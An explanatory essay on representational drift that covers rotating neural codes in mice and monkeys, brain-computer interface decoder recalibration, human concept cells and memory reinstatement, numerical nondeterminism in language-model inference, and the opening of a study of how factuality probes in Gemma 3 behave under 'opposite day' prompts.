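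### A rotation that keeps the geometry

If the whole population rotates, each activity vector x becomes Qx, where Q is the rotation. The old weights now give w · Qx, which is generally a different number. But if the weights rotate too, the original output returns:

(Qw) · (Qx) = w · x

When neural activity rotates, the readout has to rotate with it to keep behaviour stable. Rotating both leaves every dot product between them unchanged. A single correction therefore repairs the readout for every stimulus, including any that the animal has not met since the change.

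Peters and colleagues found drift of roughly this kind in the mouse cortex. They divided their figure-of-eight maze into 36 positions and, for each session, correlated the population's activity at every pair of positions. The resulting tables hardly changed between sessions, correlating at 0.957 on average and at 0.939 even for the most distant sessions. Fitting a rotation from one session to another raised the correlation between the activity vectors from 0.334 to 0.979.

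The second result adds little to the first, since two sets of vectors with the same dot products can always be rotated or reflected onto each other. The first result is also compared with a weak baseline, the correlation of 0.21 found after shuffling the positions. A mouse passes through neighbouring positions in quick succession and calcium signals change slowly, so the activity at neighbouring positions will look alike in any session, and shuffling removes this similarity. Still, the tables barely changed over 47 days, while the activity at a given position lost most of its resemblance to the original.

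Cortical regions also tend to drift more than expected in the same sessions (a correlation of 0.66 between regions). If the representations in regions that exchange signals rotated together, each region could still decode the others' signals. However, the correlation compares only the amount of change in each region, not its direction.

A more demanding test is whether a map fitted to some neurons predicts what happens to others. Faillace, Go and colleagues (2025), in *Single neuron representational drift in CA1*, aligned hippocampal activity across three days of recording as mice ran on circular tracks. The alignment predicted how individual neurons would change their tuning, including neurons they had left out when computing it. This would be hard to explain if each cell drifted independently. But the same procedure could also align activity from different tracks and even different mice.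 All the tracks were circular, so the alignment may mainly recover their shape.

The longest recordings come from monkeys. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, recorded from six monkeys as they reached for targets, following one of them for two years. Their electrodes picked up about a hundred signals in each brain area. They reduced each day's signals to a few patterns of shared activity, ten in the primary motor cortex. To align the days, they used *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of time courses as similar as possible. In one monkey's motor cortex, activity from different days was 93 percent as similar as activity from the same day after alignment, compared with 38 percent without it.

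Aligning the activity also helped decoders work on days other than the one they were trained on. In one example from the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, a classifier trained and tested on the same day identified the intended target 73 percent of the time. On another day, it was right 54 percent of the time with aligned activity and 23 percent with the raw recordings. Guessing among the eight targets would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

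Much of the change that the alignment corrected arose because the electrodes had started to pick up different neurons, not because of drift. The result mainly shows that different samples of cells reflect the same shared patterns. Canonical correlation analysis can stretch the activity as well as rotate it, so a good match does not establish that the geometry stayed the same. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that the method would hide any real linear change in the brain. However, alignment got worse when they distorted the activity nonlinearly, which shows that the method cannot match everything.

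*Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* makes the result harder to interpret, because it found matching patterns in different monkeys with the same method. If activity from two different brains can be aligned, then aligning activity within one brain need not mean that its circuit stayed the same. Similar movements may simply require similar activity. But Gallego and colleagues cite simulations in which artificial networks reproduced a monkey's muscle activity with quite different internal dynamics, unless the training favoured simple solutions. The activity behind a fixed behaviour can therefore vary to some extent, but how much is an open question.

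### When does the task determine the geometry?

Braun and colleagues answered this exactly for the two-layer linear network described earlier, with hidden activity W₁x and output W₂W₁x. They group the weight settings that give the same output by how much the hidden activity can still vary.

In the least restricted group, the hidden layer may stretch some directions and carry input features that the task does not need, as long as the second layer cancels their effect. The similarities among hidden responses can therefore take almost any form. In a more restricted group, the weights or the hidden activity are as small as the task allows. The training data then determine all the similarities, and the hidden activity can only rotate or reflect.

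Simulated networks drifted at random within each group. In the unrestricted group, measures of geometry fluctuated unpredictably even though the network's output on its training data never changed. In the restricted group, these measures stayed constant. A fixed decoder is no more reliable there, however, because the hidden activity can still rotate.

A tolerance for noisy weights could push a network into the restricted group. Suppose small random errors E₁ and E₂ disturb the two layers. The output becomes

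(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁)x = W₂W₁x + E₂W₁x + W₂E₁x + E₂E₁x

The first term on the right is the correct output. The second grows with the size of the hidden activity and the third with the size of the output weights, while the average size of the last is the same for every solution. When the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected extra error is proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant

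where X contains all the training inputs. Take a network with one hidden unit, an input of 1 and weights a and 1/a. Its output is always 1. The two squared terms add up to 2 if a = 1, but to about 9.1 if a = 3, so the lopsided network suffers more from the same noise. In a larger network, this pressure works against stretching but not against rotation, which leaves both sizes unchanged.

Neither noise in the input nor a need to perform well on new data has this effect. Since the brain's connections are always changing, tolerance for noisy connections seems a plausible reason why cortical drift looks like a rotation. This remains a conjecture, because the proof covers only linear networks. In simulations of nonlinear networks that recognised handwritten digits, weight noise also did more harm when the networks had redundant or rescaled units, though duplicating units reduced the harm slightly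 by averaging out the noise.

### The counterexample from smell

Geometry apparently did not survive in the piriform cortex, which makes it harder to explain most drift with a single account. For each day, Schoonover and colleagues tabulated the correlations between responses to different odours. The overall difference between two days' tables grew with the time between recordings and approached the value for shuffled odour labels. They had deliberately chosen odours that were very different from one another. Earlier work had found that the relations among very similar odours match across animals, but had found no such match for dissimilar ones.

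Schaffer (2023), in *Stable geometry is inevitable in drifting neural representations*, argues that the geometry was probably stable and that the recordings included too few neurons to reveal it. His argument concerns a layer of cells that receives input from another layer. A simple version supposes that M receiving cells have random weights, so that cell i responds to input x with wᵢ · x. The dot product of the responses to two inputs is then

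Σ (wᵢ · x)(wᵢ · x′) ≈ c (x · x′)

where c is a constant. The approximation holds when M is large because the weights then cover all directions about evenly. (Mathematicians call a set of vectors for which it holds exactly a *tight frame*.) If new random weights replaced all the old ones, every cell's tuning would change, but the relations among the responses would still follow those among the inputs. Since the olfactory bulb's activity is fairly stable, the geometry in the piriform cortex should be stable too.

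With M cells, the measured similarity of two unrelated patterns is typically off by about 1/√M, or 0.1 for the hundred or so cells in a piriform session. Such errors could produce the gradual change that Schoonover and colleagues saw. While the cells keep their tuning, the same errors recur each day and the similarity tables agree. As the tuning drifts, new errors replace the old ones and the tables agree less and less, even if the geometry of the full population has not changed. Dissimilar odours make this worse, because their true similarities are all low, which leaves little real variation to detect among the errors.

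The piriform recordings are therefore weaker evidence against stable geometry than they appear, but "inevitable" is too strong. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* simulated an olfactory bulb whose activity kept its basic geometry while the piriform layer's changed. The simulated piriform cells were also connected to each other, and the two-layer argument omits such connections. Recording several thousand piriform cells at once, with both similar and dissimilar odours, could resolve the question.

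Even if Schaffer is right that the geometry is stable, that does not explain how the mice kept retreating from an odour they had learned to fear, because a fixed readout would still fail. Either the cells that receive input from the piriform cortex adjusted, or the reaction did not depend on that area. Schoonover and colleagues take the second possibility seriously and question whether the piriform cortex is where the brain ultimately identifies odours.

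### A readout that keeps adjusting

A readout can follow a changing population if it can tell when its output is wrong. Suppose the correct output is t and the current activity is x. A standard learning rule changes the weights by

Δw = η (t − w · x) x

where η sets the size of the step. If the output is too low, the rule strengthens the connections from the cells that are active at the time. With η = 1/|x|², one step makes the output for this x exactly right. When drift is slow, the old weights are still nearly correct each time the pattern returns, so a small correction is enough.

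Zhu and colleagues' data show that drift in the mouse visual cortex is slow enough for a regularly retrained decoder to track. A decoder trained on the first seven days made more and more errors in identifying which of 100 natural images a mouse was seeing, but one retrained each day on the previous seven days did not get worse over the experiment. However, the researchers supplied the correct image for each training example. A brain would need its own source of correct answers, perhaps the result of an action or another area whose activity is more stable.

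The rule also corrects only patterns that occur, so a memory unused for a year would get no corrections. Corrections learned from everyday patterns could carry over to the unused one if the population has rotated, but not if each pattern drifts in its own way. This is a reason to care about geometry even when the readout can learn.

### How long does a fixed decoder last in a person?

Brain-computer interfaces are a practical test of these ideas. They let people with paralysis control a cursor, a robotic arm or a speech program through a decoder that reads their brain activity. Users can't operate the device while the decoder is being recalibrated.

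Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, analysed 73 sessions over five years from one man with electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. For pairs of sessions, they trained a decoder on the earlier one and tested it on the later one. Two things went wrong:

- The average activity on each electrode shifted, which pushed the cursor steadily to one side. After one to two weeks, this push was typically 79 percent as strong as the man's own greatest effort, enough to make control almost impossible.
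- The relation between activity and intended direction changed. Even after the researchers had corrected the averages, the share of the variation in intended movement that the decoder could predict fell from 39 percent within a session to 21 percent after one to two weeks.

The weights of decoders fitted one to two weeks apart differed by an angle of 71 degrees. Much of this angle reflects noise in the fitting, because two decoders from the same session differed by 41 degrees. The electrodes also shift and deteriorate, so the brain's own code probably lasts longer than a decoder does. Without correction, a decoder lasts days, or at best a week or two.

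Correcting the averages is easy, and an alignment map can recover some of the remaining loss. One method that Wilson and colleagues tested finds the main patterns of shared activity on each day and rotates the new patterns onto the old ones, without using data on where the person wanted to move. On pairs of days that were not too different, it reached about 90 percent of the score of a decoder retrained with known targets, compared with 78 percent for correcting the averages alone. But every method they tried failed once the decoding directions had turned by about 90 degrees.

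One remedy is to rotate each day's activity to align it with the previous day's. In a simulation of 60 days, a chain of these rotations worked much better than a single rotation across the whole gap, but the simulated user still took about twice as long to reach a target as with daily retraining. Each rotation adds a small error, and the method cannot correct the errors as they accumulate.

Wilson and colleagues' own method recalibrates the decoder from its output. It assumes that a person moving a cursor is heading for a target. It calculates from the cursor's noisy path which target was most probable at each moment, and how certain this is. It then retrains the decoder as if these guesses were correct, giving more weight to the more certain ones. At the end of the simulated 60 days, the user needed 1.50 seconds per target, compared with 1.54 with full retraining and 9.57 with a decoder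 whose directions were never updated. The simulated drift was unusually even from day to day, which suits a method that takes small steps.

The method also worked for a month with the man himself, with no retraining on known targets, and generally outperformed both the rotation and a fixed decoder with corrected averages. The fixed decoder unexpectedly got faster, from 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 to 3.6 on day 28, apparently because the activity had moved back towards its original pattern. At least in this person, decoders get worse partly because of temporary variation rather than drift. Interfaces for writing can similarly use a language model to correct the decoder's spelling errors, then retrain the decoder with the corrected text as labels. One participant's handwriting decoder stayed accurate for more than a year with this method.

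Fixed decoders last much longer with electrodes that lie on the surface of the brain. In *Stable decoding from a speech BCI enables control*, Luo, Angrick and colleagues (2023) tested a decoder for six spoken commands in a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Its accuracy stayed at about 89 percent for three months without retraining. ScienceAlert reports that another man used a robotic arm for seven months without major readjustment, whereas such systems typically last a few days.

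A surface electrode adds up the activity of many thousands of neurons, so it behaves like the cell with weights (1, 1) in the earlier example, and changes that cancel within the sum don't affect it. But the sum loses detail. Six commands are still easy to tell apart, whereas the speech interface in Card (2026), *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface*, uses four arrays of electrodes inside the cortex to choose among 125,000 words. The activity can change in far fewer directions without causing errors in a decoder that has to make such fine distinctions.

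The person using the interface also helps to keep it working. In simulations with a user who could see the cursor, Wilson and colleagues' method recovered from a decoder misalignment of 70 degrees, although it could not correct a badly misaligned decoder using recorded data. The user sees the cursor going off course and steers it back, so even a poor decoder's output ends up near the intended target and provides a usable label. Animals also see the results of their movements and could use them to correct a drifting readout.

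## Do human concepts and memories have lasting neural patterns?

If the concept of a friend has a lasting neural pattern, some of the same activity should appear each time a person thinks of that friend, whether they are seeing a photograph, hearing the friend's name or remembering a dinner. The best candidates for such a pattern are *concept cells*, neurons in the medial temporal lobe that respond to different pictures of one person or object and also to the name. This region is deep in the brain and includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

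### How researchers find concept cells

Researchers can record these cells only because some people with epilepsy need electrodes in their brains. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of patients. Surgery may help them, but surgeons must first find where the seizures begin, which can require placing electrodes deep in the brain for a few days to a couple of weeks. Wires 40 micrometres thick stick out from the tips of these electrodes and pick up the spikes of nearby neurons (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*).

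To find out what the neurons respond to, researchers show the patient about 100 pictures of relatives, celebrities, landmarks and animals, six times each. They look for cells that fire after one picture and use that picture in further experiments. On average, a cell responds to 1 to 3 percent of the pictures, and the response starts about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears.

The most famous of these cells fired to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, landmarks and animals. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the original report of a cell that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. A photograph and a spoken name share no sensory features, so the cell must respond to something more abstract.

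No concept depends on a single cell. If each concept had only one neuron, the chance of finding it would be close to zero, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who discovered the Aniston cell, told Quanta Magazine in *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories* (2025). By one estimate, fewer than a million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe represent any given concept, and each neuron helps represent 50 to 150 concepts. These figures are upper limits, because the pictures showed things that mattered to the patients and an experiment with 100 pictures easily misses the most selective cells. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also fired to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, but not when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt.

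### How long has anyone followed a concept cell?

The longest follow-up of identified concept cells seems to be about one day. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units (single neurons, or small groups that they could not separate) in 17 patients. They tested the units in the morning, twice in the evening and the next morning, and recorded throughout the night to keep track of each one. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name. Many of the concept cells kept the same preference for at least 24 hours.

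A day is too short to rule out drift at the rates seen in mice. At the average rate of change in the piriform cortex over the first eight days, R² between responses would fall by only about 7 percent in one day. Niediek and colleagues also retested no more than 12 pictures per patient, each chosen because some cell had responded to it that morning, so they would have missed any new response to a concept outside this set.

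In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded most of their patients more than once, with an average of 47 hours between sessions. But they chose new pictures for each session, so they could not test whether a cell kept its preference from one session to the next.

Recordings from monkeys last longer. *Long-Term Stability of Visual Pattern Selective Responses of Monkey Temporal Lobe Neurons* reports stable preferences in single cells for up to two weeks, and the face-selective cells described earlier stayed stable for up to a year. These cells are in visual areas of the temporal lobe, which send signals to the medial temporal lobe. Concept cells may therefore receive stable input, but their responses could still drift, as responses in the mouse piriform cortex do despite fairly stable input.

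Some evidence suggests that the cells that respond to a concept change over the years. Pictures of the researchers, whom the patients had only just met, were among the most likely to make a cell fire, so cells can start responding to a new concept within days. In one patient, a cell responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton a month before their wedding, when they were constantly in the news, although the patient had no great interest in the royal family. Rey and colleagues speculate that the number of cells that respond to such a concept may change once the event loses its relevance, but nobody has followed a patient long enough to find out.

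### Does context change the response?

In rodents and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether human neurons do the same. For each session, they chose two people or places, at least one of which had made a neuron fire, and wrote two stories about each. In one story, the narrator is travelling at Christmas, visits the Iguazu waterfalls and runs into Jackie Chan. The other story about Chan has a different setting. Nine patients learned the four stories and retold them aloud 10 to 15 times.

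Of the 737 units, 33 responded more to one person or place than to the other while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of these also responded differently to the two stories about that person or place. The researchers could test 22 of the 33 during recall, when no picture of the person was on the screen, and none responded differently to the two stories. A decoder that used all the units identified the person or place correctly 84 percent of the time but the story only 46 percent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. Because failing to find a difference does not show that the responses were the same, the researchers also tested whether any difference was smaller than a set limit. At least 95 percent of the comparisons passed these equivalence tests.

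Bausch and colleagues found that context had more influence. Their patients read a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", then saw two pictures and chose the one that best answered it. Of 3,109 neurons in 16 patients, 597 distinguished the pictures, and 73 of these (12 percent) also fired differently depending on the question. In the hippocampus, the proportion was 21 percent. One cell responded only to a picture of a hamburger, but more strongly when the question was which item the patient had last seen in real life. Another 127 neurons responded to the question whichever picture was on the screen. Only 50 of the 3,109 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question.

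The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 12 percent of cells are sensitive to context, the expected number among Rey and colleagues' 33 cells is about four, and the chance of finding one or none is about 8 percent. Bausch and colleagues also showed each picture about 30 times with each question, so they could detect weaker effects. Their questions changed what the patient had to do with the picture, whereas Rey and colleagues' stories only supplied background.

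In both experiments, most of the cells that responded to a picture did so regardless of context. Bausch and colleagues trained a decoder to identify pictures under some questions, and it was right 99.5 percent of the time when tested under others. This figure is inflated because they chose pictures that evoked strong responses and pooled neurons from many sessions. The result still shows that a fixed readout can identify a concept in a context it was not trained on. One of the assumptions behind activation steering is that the same is true of a model.

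Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, recorded from 30 people and found hippocampal neurons that seemed to represent a whole episode rather than any person or thing in it. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* similarly reports a signal specific to individual remembered words, carried by very few cells and found only in the hippocampus.

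Such cells could exist alongside concept cells, but Rey and colleagues should then have found some. They looked at the 704 units that had not responded to either person or place during learning, and none distinguished the stories. They also question earlier evidence for such cells because one experiment allowed only one learning trial, so it is unclear how reliable the responses were. But their own patients heard each story many times, and a cell that marks a unique event might not respond to a story on its tenth repetition. Recording the same cells during both single-trial and repeated learning could test this.

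If context doesn't change how most cells fire, the brain needs another way to tell two meetings with the same friend apart. Rey and colleagues propose that the cells for the friend fire together with the cells for the place of each meeting. Bausch and colleagues found separate neurons for pictures and questions, which fits this idea.

### Does remembering bring back the original activity?

Recall is a useful test of recurrence because the stimulus is absent. The return of activity from the original experience is called *reinstatement*. Researchers record a pattern eᵢ while a person experiences item i (encoding) and a pattern rᵢ while the person recalls it. They then calculate

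reinstatement = average of corr(eᵢ, rᵢ) − average of corr(eᵢ, rⱼ), where j is a different item

Researchers subtract the correlation for mismatched items because any two patterns from the same brain region tend to be somewhat alike. If the correlation is 0.30 for matching items and 0.25 for mismatched ones, only the difference of 0.05 reflects the particular memory.

Niediek and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with single cells. They wrote each patient a story built around 6 to 12 pictures that had made cells fire. The patient learned the story in the evening and then named the items in order, six times. After each answer, the correct picture appeared. The researchers measured each cell's firing in the five seconds before this picture, and compared the firing during recall of the cell's preferred concept with the firing during recall of the other items. They had identified these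 preferences before the patients saw the story, so learning the story could not have created them.

When patients recalled a hippocampal concept cell's preferred concept, the cell fired on average about 1.5 standard deviations above its usual level. The increase was about 0.75 standard deviations in the amygdala and was not significant in the parahippocampal cortex. Patients said the name within the five-second window, so hearing their own voices may have contributed to the increase. That can't explain all of the results, because Rey and colleagues could decode which person a patient was about to name roughly 2.5 seconds in advance.

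Reinstatement was incomplete in Rey and colleagues' experiment. Of the 22 cells that responded during learning, 6 did not respond significantly during recall. Responses during recall were also weaker and more spread out in time. The strength of a cell's response during learning had a correlation of 0.60 with the strength of its response during recall, but this may be partly because some cells fire strongly whatever the task.

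Some of the activity may also return during sleep. Niediek and colleagues found that pairs of hippocampal concept cells that responded to parts of the same story tended to fire together during deep sleep, especially during ripples (brief bursts of fast electrical activity). Their spike counts correlated at 0.18 during ripples, compared with 0.04 for pairs of unresponsive cells with similar firing rates. The cells did not fire in the order of the story, whereas rodent place cells can replay a route in sequence.

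It is less certain that learning the story caused the cells to fire together, because some of them may have tended to do so already. Using the larger group of cells that responded to one picture, the researchers compared how strongly each pair was correlated during recall and at other times. The correlations during recall were related to those during later sleep (0.20) and slightly more strongly to those before learning (0.22). Only the first relation was significant, because the researchers had data from fewer pairs for the second.

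### Memories that change between perception and recall

Most studies of reinstatement use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and a region's pattern is the list of signals from its voxels. *Decoding Individual Episodic Memory Traces in the Human Hippocampus* reports that a classifier could identify which of several events a person was recalling from hippocampal patterns. Such classification works only if a memory's pattern is similar each time the person recalls it.

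*Reinstatement of memory representations for lifelike events* compared people's neural patterns as they watched videos, recalled them soon afterwards and recalled them again a week later. In the posterior medial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, the patterns specific to each video were about equally similar across all three stages.

If the first recall had transformed the memory into a new version, the two recalls should have resembled each other more than either resembled the original viewing. They did resemble each other across more of the brain than they resembled the viewing, but the difference was not significant.

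Other experiments do find changes. *Differential Mnemonic Contributions of Cortical Representations during Encoding and Retrieval* describes a shift that several teams have observed. Information about an object is strongest in visual areas at the back and underside of the brain while people look at it, but strongest in the parietal cortex, higher up, when they remember it. Someone who looked only at the visual areas would miss much of the information and conclude that most of the representation had not returned.

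The way people recall an event also affects the pattern. In *Neural signatures associated with temporal compression in the verbal retelling*, people described a film they had seen. When they summarised part of the film, activity in the posterior medial cortex resembled the original viewing less than when they retold it moment by moment. The study also looked for changes between viewing and recall that were specific to an event but shared across people. Noise or fading alone could not explain such changes, because noise would alter each person's pattern differently.

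*Concurrent representations of reinstated and transformed memories and their modulation by reward* (Schultz, Stoffregen and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinstatement and transformation can occur together, based on a study of 40 people. A remembered concept may therefore bring back part of the earlier pattern in one region while another region holds a more general version. None of these comparisons shows that the returning pattern causes the memory. Researchers have tested that in mice by artificially reactivating memory cells.

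### A year of scans of the visual cortex

The longest test of drift in people uses fMRI. In *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, Zvi Roth and Elisha Merriam analysed scans of eight people who viewed thousands of photographs in at least 30 sessions over about a year. They fitted a model that predicts each voxel's response from the orientation and fineness of the lines in a picture, because each photograph appeared at most three times and responses to it could not be compared across every session. They fitted the model to one session and tested it on the others. If a voxel's responses had not changed, the model should have predicted them equally well however far apart the sessions were.

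The predictions got worse as the gap grew. The correlation between accuracy and the number of sessions in between was only −0.17, but the decline was significant in all eight people. The measure of accuracy was

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the measured response, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average measured response. When the researchers used the correlation between y and ŷ instead, the decline disappeared.

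Suppose the model predicts responses of 1, 2 and 3 to three pictures, and the voxel's actual responses are 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1, because the voxel still ranks and spaces the pictures as predicted. But R² is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, because every prediction is too low. When the researchers subtracted each voxel's average for the session, they could no longer detect the drift in R², so the voxels had mostly kept their preferences while their average response moved up or down.

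Roth and Merriam then used the fitted models to simulate the whole area's response to 100 pictures. The simulated patterns for a given picture became less alike as the gap between sessions grew, but the similarities between patterns for different pictures did not change detectably. A shift in each voxel's baseline would have roughly this effect, since it alters the response to every picture in the same way. The simulation leaves out anything the models do not capture, so it is weaker evidence for stable geometry than direct measurements would be.

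The cause of the shift is unknown. Over the months, participants may have become used to the scanner and less alert, which could change the average response. They may also have moved their eyes differently. The eye-tracking study described earlier found a very small change in eye movements over three weeks, but the gaze and pupil-size recordings from the year of scans were not good enough to check.

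Another possible cause is *repetition suppression*, the weakening of responses to a repeated stimulus, which can be strong in single cells. When Rey and colleagues showed patients the same pictures 25 to 35 times in one session, the responses of concept cells weakened over roughly the first 15 showings and then levelled off, still above the cells' resting activity. Researchers who compared only the beginning and end of such a session could mistake this weakening for drift.

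Roth and Merriam (2025), in *Representational drift and repetition suppression*, asked whether repetition suppression explained the drift they had found. Their simulations showed that it could in principle. But they still found drift when they repeated the analysis using only each person's first viewing of each photograph, with the same number of trials from every session. They also found significant drift in two of the three people in another set of scans, in which most pictures appeared only once.

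This is good evidence that the drift does not come from weakening responses to particular repeated pictures. A more general effect could still explain it, such as a weaker response to any photograph after seeing thousands of them, or the loss of alertness that the researchers had already suggested.

### What voxels and single cells can show

A voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so independent changes in each neuron mostly cancel out. Suppose a voxel contains 100,000 neurons and each one's response to a picture changes at random by about 50 percent. The average response would typically change by 50/√100,000, or about 0.16 percent, which a scanner could not detect. Every neuron in a person's visual cortex could therefore change its tuning while the voxels looked stable.

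fMRI can detect drift only when many neighbouring neurons change in the same way. This limit, rather than a difference between humans and mice, may explain why Roth and Merriam saw shifts in average response but no change in preference, while experiments in mice found both.

Likewise, for the videos that people remembered for a week, the cells active during the second recall could have been entirely different from those active during the viewing, as long as each voxel's total activity stayed about the same. A stable voxel pattern does show that the distribution of activity across the region has lasted.

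Scanners are even less suited to detecting concept cells, because at most about one neuron in a thousand represents a given concept and neighbouring neurons usually respond to unrelated ones. This may also explain why fMRI studies have often found strong effects of context in the human hippocampus, whereas Rey and colleagues found almost none. If a person and a place each have their own cells, changing the place changes the total activity in a voxel even though no cell responds differently to the person.

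Recording single cells avoids this averaging but has other limits. Doctors choose where the electrodes go, and researchers can't tell which part of the hippocampus a wire has reached, so they can't compare human CA1 with mouse CA1. They also mostly study cells that respond to one of about 100 pictures. The electrodes usually come out within two weeks, and even before then, it is as hard as in animals to be sure that a cell recorded in one session is the same cell in the next. Brain-computer interfaces can stay in place for years, but the long-running ones described earlier record from areas that control movement and speech, not from the medial temporal lobe.

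## Does a language model with fixed weights represent a concept the same way each time?

Researchers can rarely follow a human concept cell for more than a day, but they can test a language model with fixed weights whenever they like. The same input produces the same activity if the arithmetic is also the same. In practice, the arithmetic often differs slightly between runs, and the same concept appears in very different contexts.

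### Why the same prompt can get different replies

Most of the variety in a chatbot's replies to the same prompt comes from the random choice of tokens. Developers can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called *temperature* to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The replies should then be identical, but they often still differ.

The remaining differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds from right to left, 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

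The reply a user gets from a language model depends on how busy the server is, because that affects the *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together. To save time, the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition. Many engineers blamed the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's many cores finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that this can't be the main cause, since the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

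The lab measured the effect by giving the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times with the temperature at zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 replies. At the next token, 992 replies gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City. When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the switch raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

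These routines still give different results on different chip designs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that makes results match across designs by restricting the chips to operations that they all round the same way.

Some models also send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, known as experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch. The model can therefore do a different calculation for the same text, even though its weights are fixed. This is a larger change than a difference in rounding.

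### How large is the noise?

A model's replies can differ more than its internal activity does. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models in two 16-bit number formats, always choosing the most probable token. Repeated runs in the same format were identical to the last bit, but switching formats changed the text for 49 to 100 percent of prompts.

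Rounding errors built up in the layers for every prompt, even when the texts matched. Whether the text changed depended mainly on how close the two leading candidates for the next token were. When a model with 1.1 billion parameters answered maths problems, the median gap between the two candidates' scores was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged and about 5.9 where they did not. In 30 of the 59 diverging cases, the two candidates were exactly tied in one of the formats. The noise in each score was typically about 0.026, so it could usually change which token was chosen only when the candidates were nearly tied.

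Once two runs have produced different tokens, they are processing different texts, so any later difference in activity is mostly context dependence, even though a rounding error started the divergence. Models that write out long chains of reasoning have many chances to diverge. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested a reasoning model under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit format, its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The standard deviation of its answer length for a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations fell to zero.

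Very small differences in the input can also vanish. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the input vectors of Llama 3.1 8B in tiny steps and recorded the final layer's activity. Most steps had no effect because rounding removed them, but a few caused sudden jumps. When the changes were much larger, the response depended on their direction rather than on rounding. Replacing a word should normally change the input by this larger amount.

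The 16-bit format that Yuan, Li and colleagues found least reliable stores each number to within about 0.4 percent, though errors can grow as they pass through the layers. For a rough comparison with neurons in the cortex, a common rule of thumb is that the variance of a neuron's spike count about equals its mean. A neuron that fires ten spikes on average would then typically differ from that average by about three spikes, or 30 percent.

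Rounding differences in a model and trial-to-trial variability in a brain also have different sources. Rounding differences are identical whenever the conditions are identical, and computing with more digits can make them as small as needed. An experimenter can't remove a brain's variability this way, and some of it reflects real changes in the animal's arousal or movement. Neither kind of noise accumulates over weeks. Rounding is a problem for anyone who needs exact replies from a model, but it is far too small to explain the changes that context causes.

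### False answers that come to look factual

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a direction in a model's activity keeps its meaning over a conversation. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. They assembled yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "yes" was correct for half of them. They gave the model each question with each answer and recorded the residual stream as it processed the word "Yes" or "No", so that they could study how it represents even answers it would not have given. They then fitted a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers, holding back a tenth of the questions to test it.

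A *margin score* summarises how well the probe separates the answers:

margin = Σ [ φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻) ]

Here qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer, aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual answer, and φ is the probe's score for an answer. If the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual one scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin, and if the scores are swapped, it adds −3. A margin near zero means the probe doesn't separate factual from non-factual answers overall, while a clearly negative margin means it scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

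In the first experiment, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of false answers. A factuality probe then scored false answers to unrelated science questions as more factual than true ones. A similar probe for ethical answers also flipped. The probes might have learned to detect whichever answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore fitted a stricter factuality probe to examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that the same direction had to work in both.

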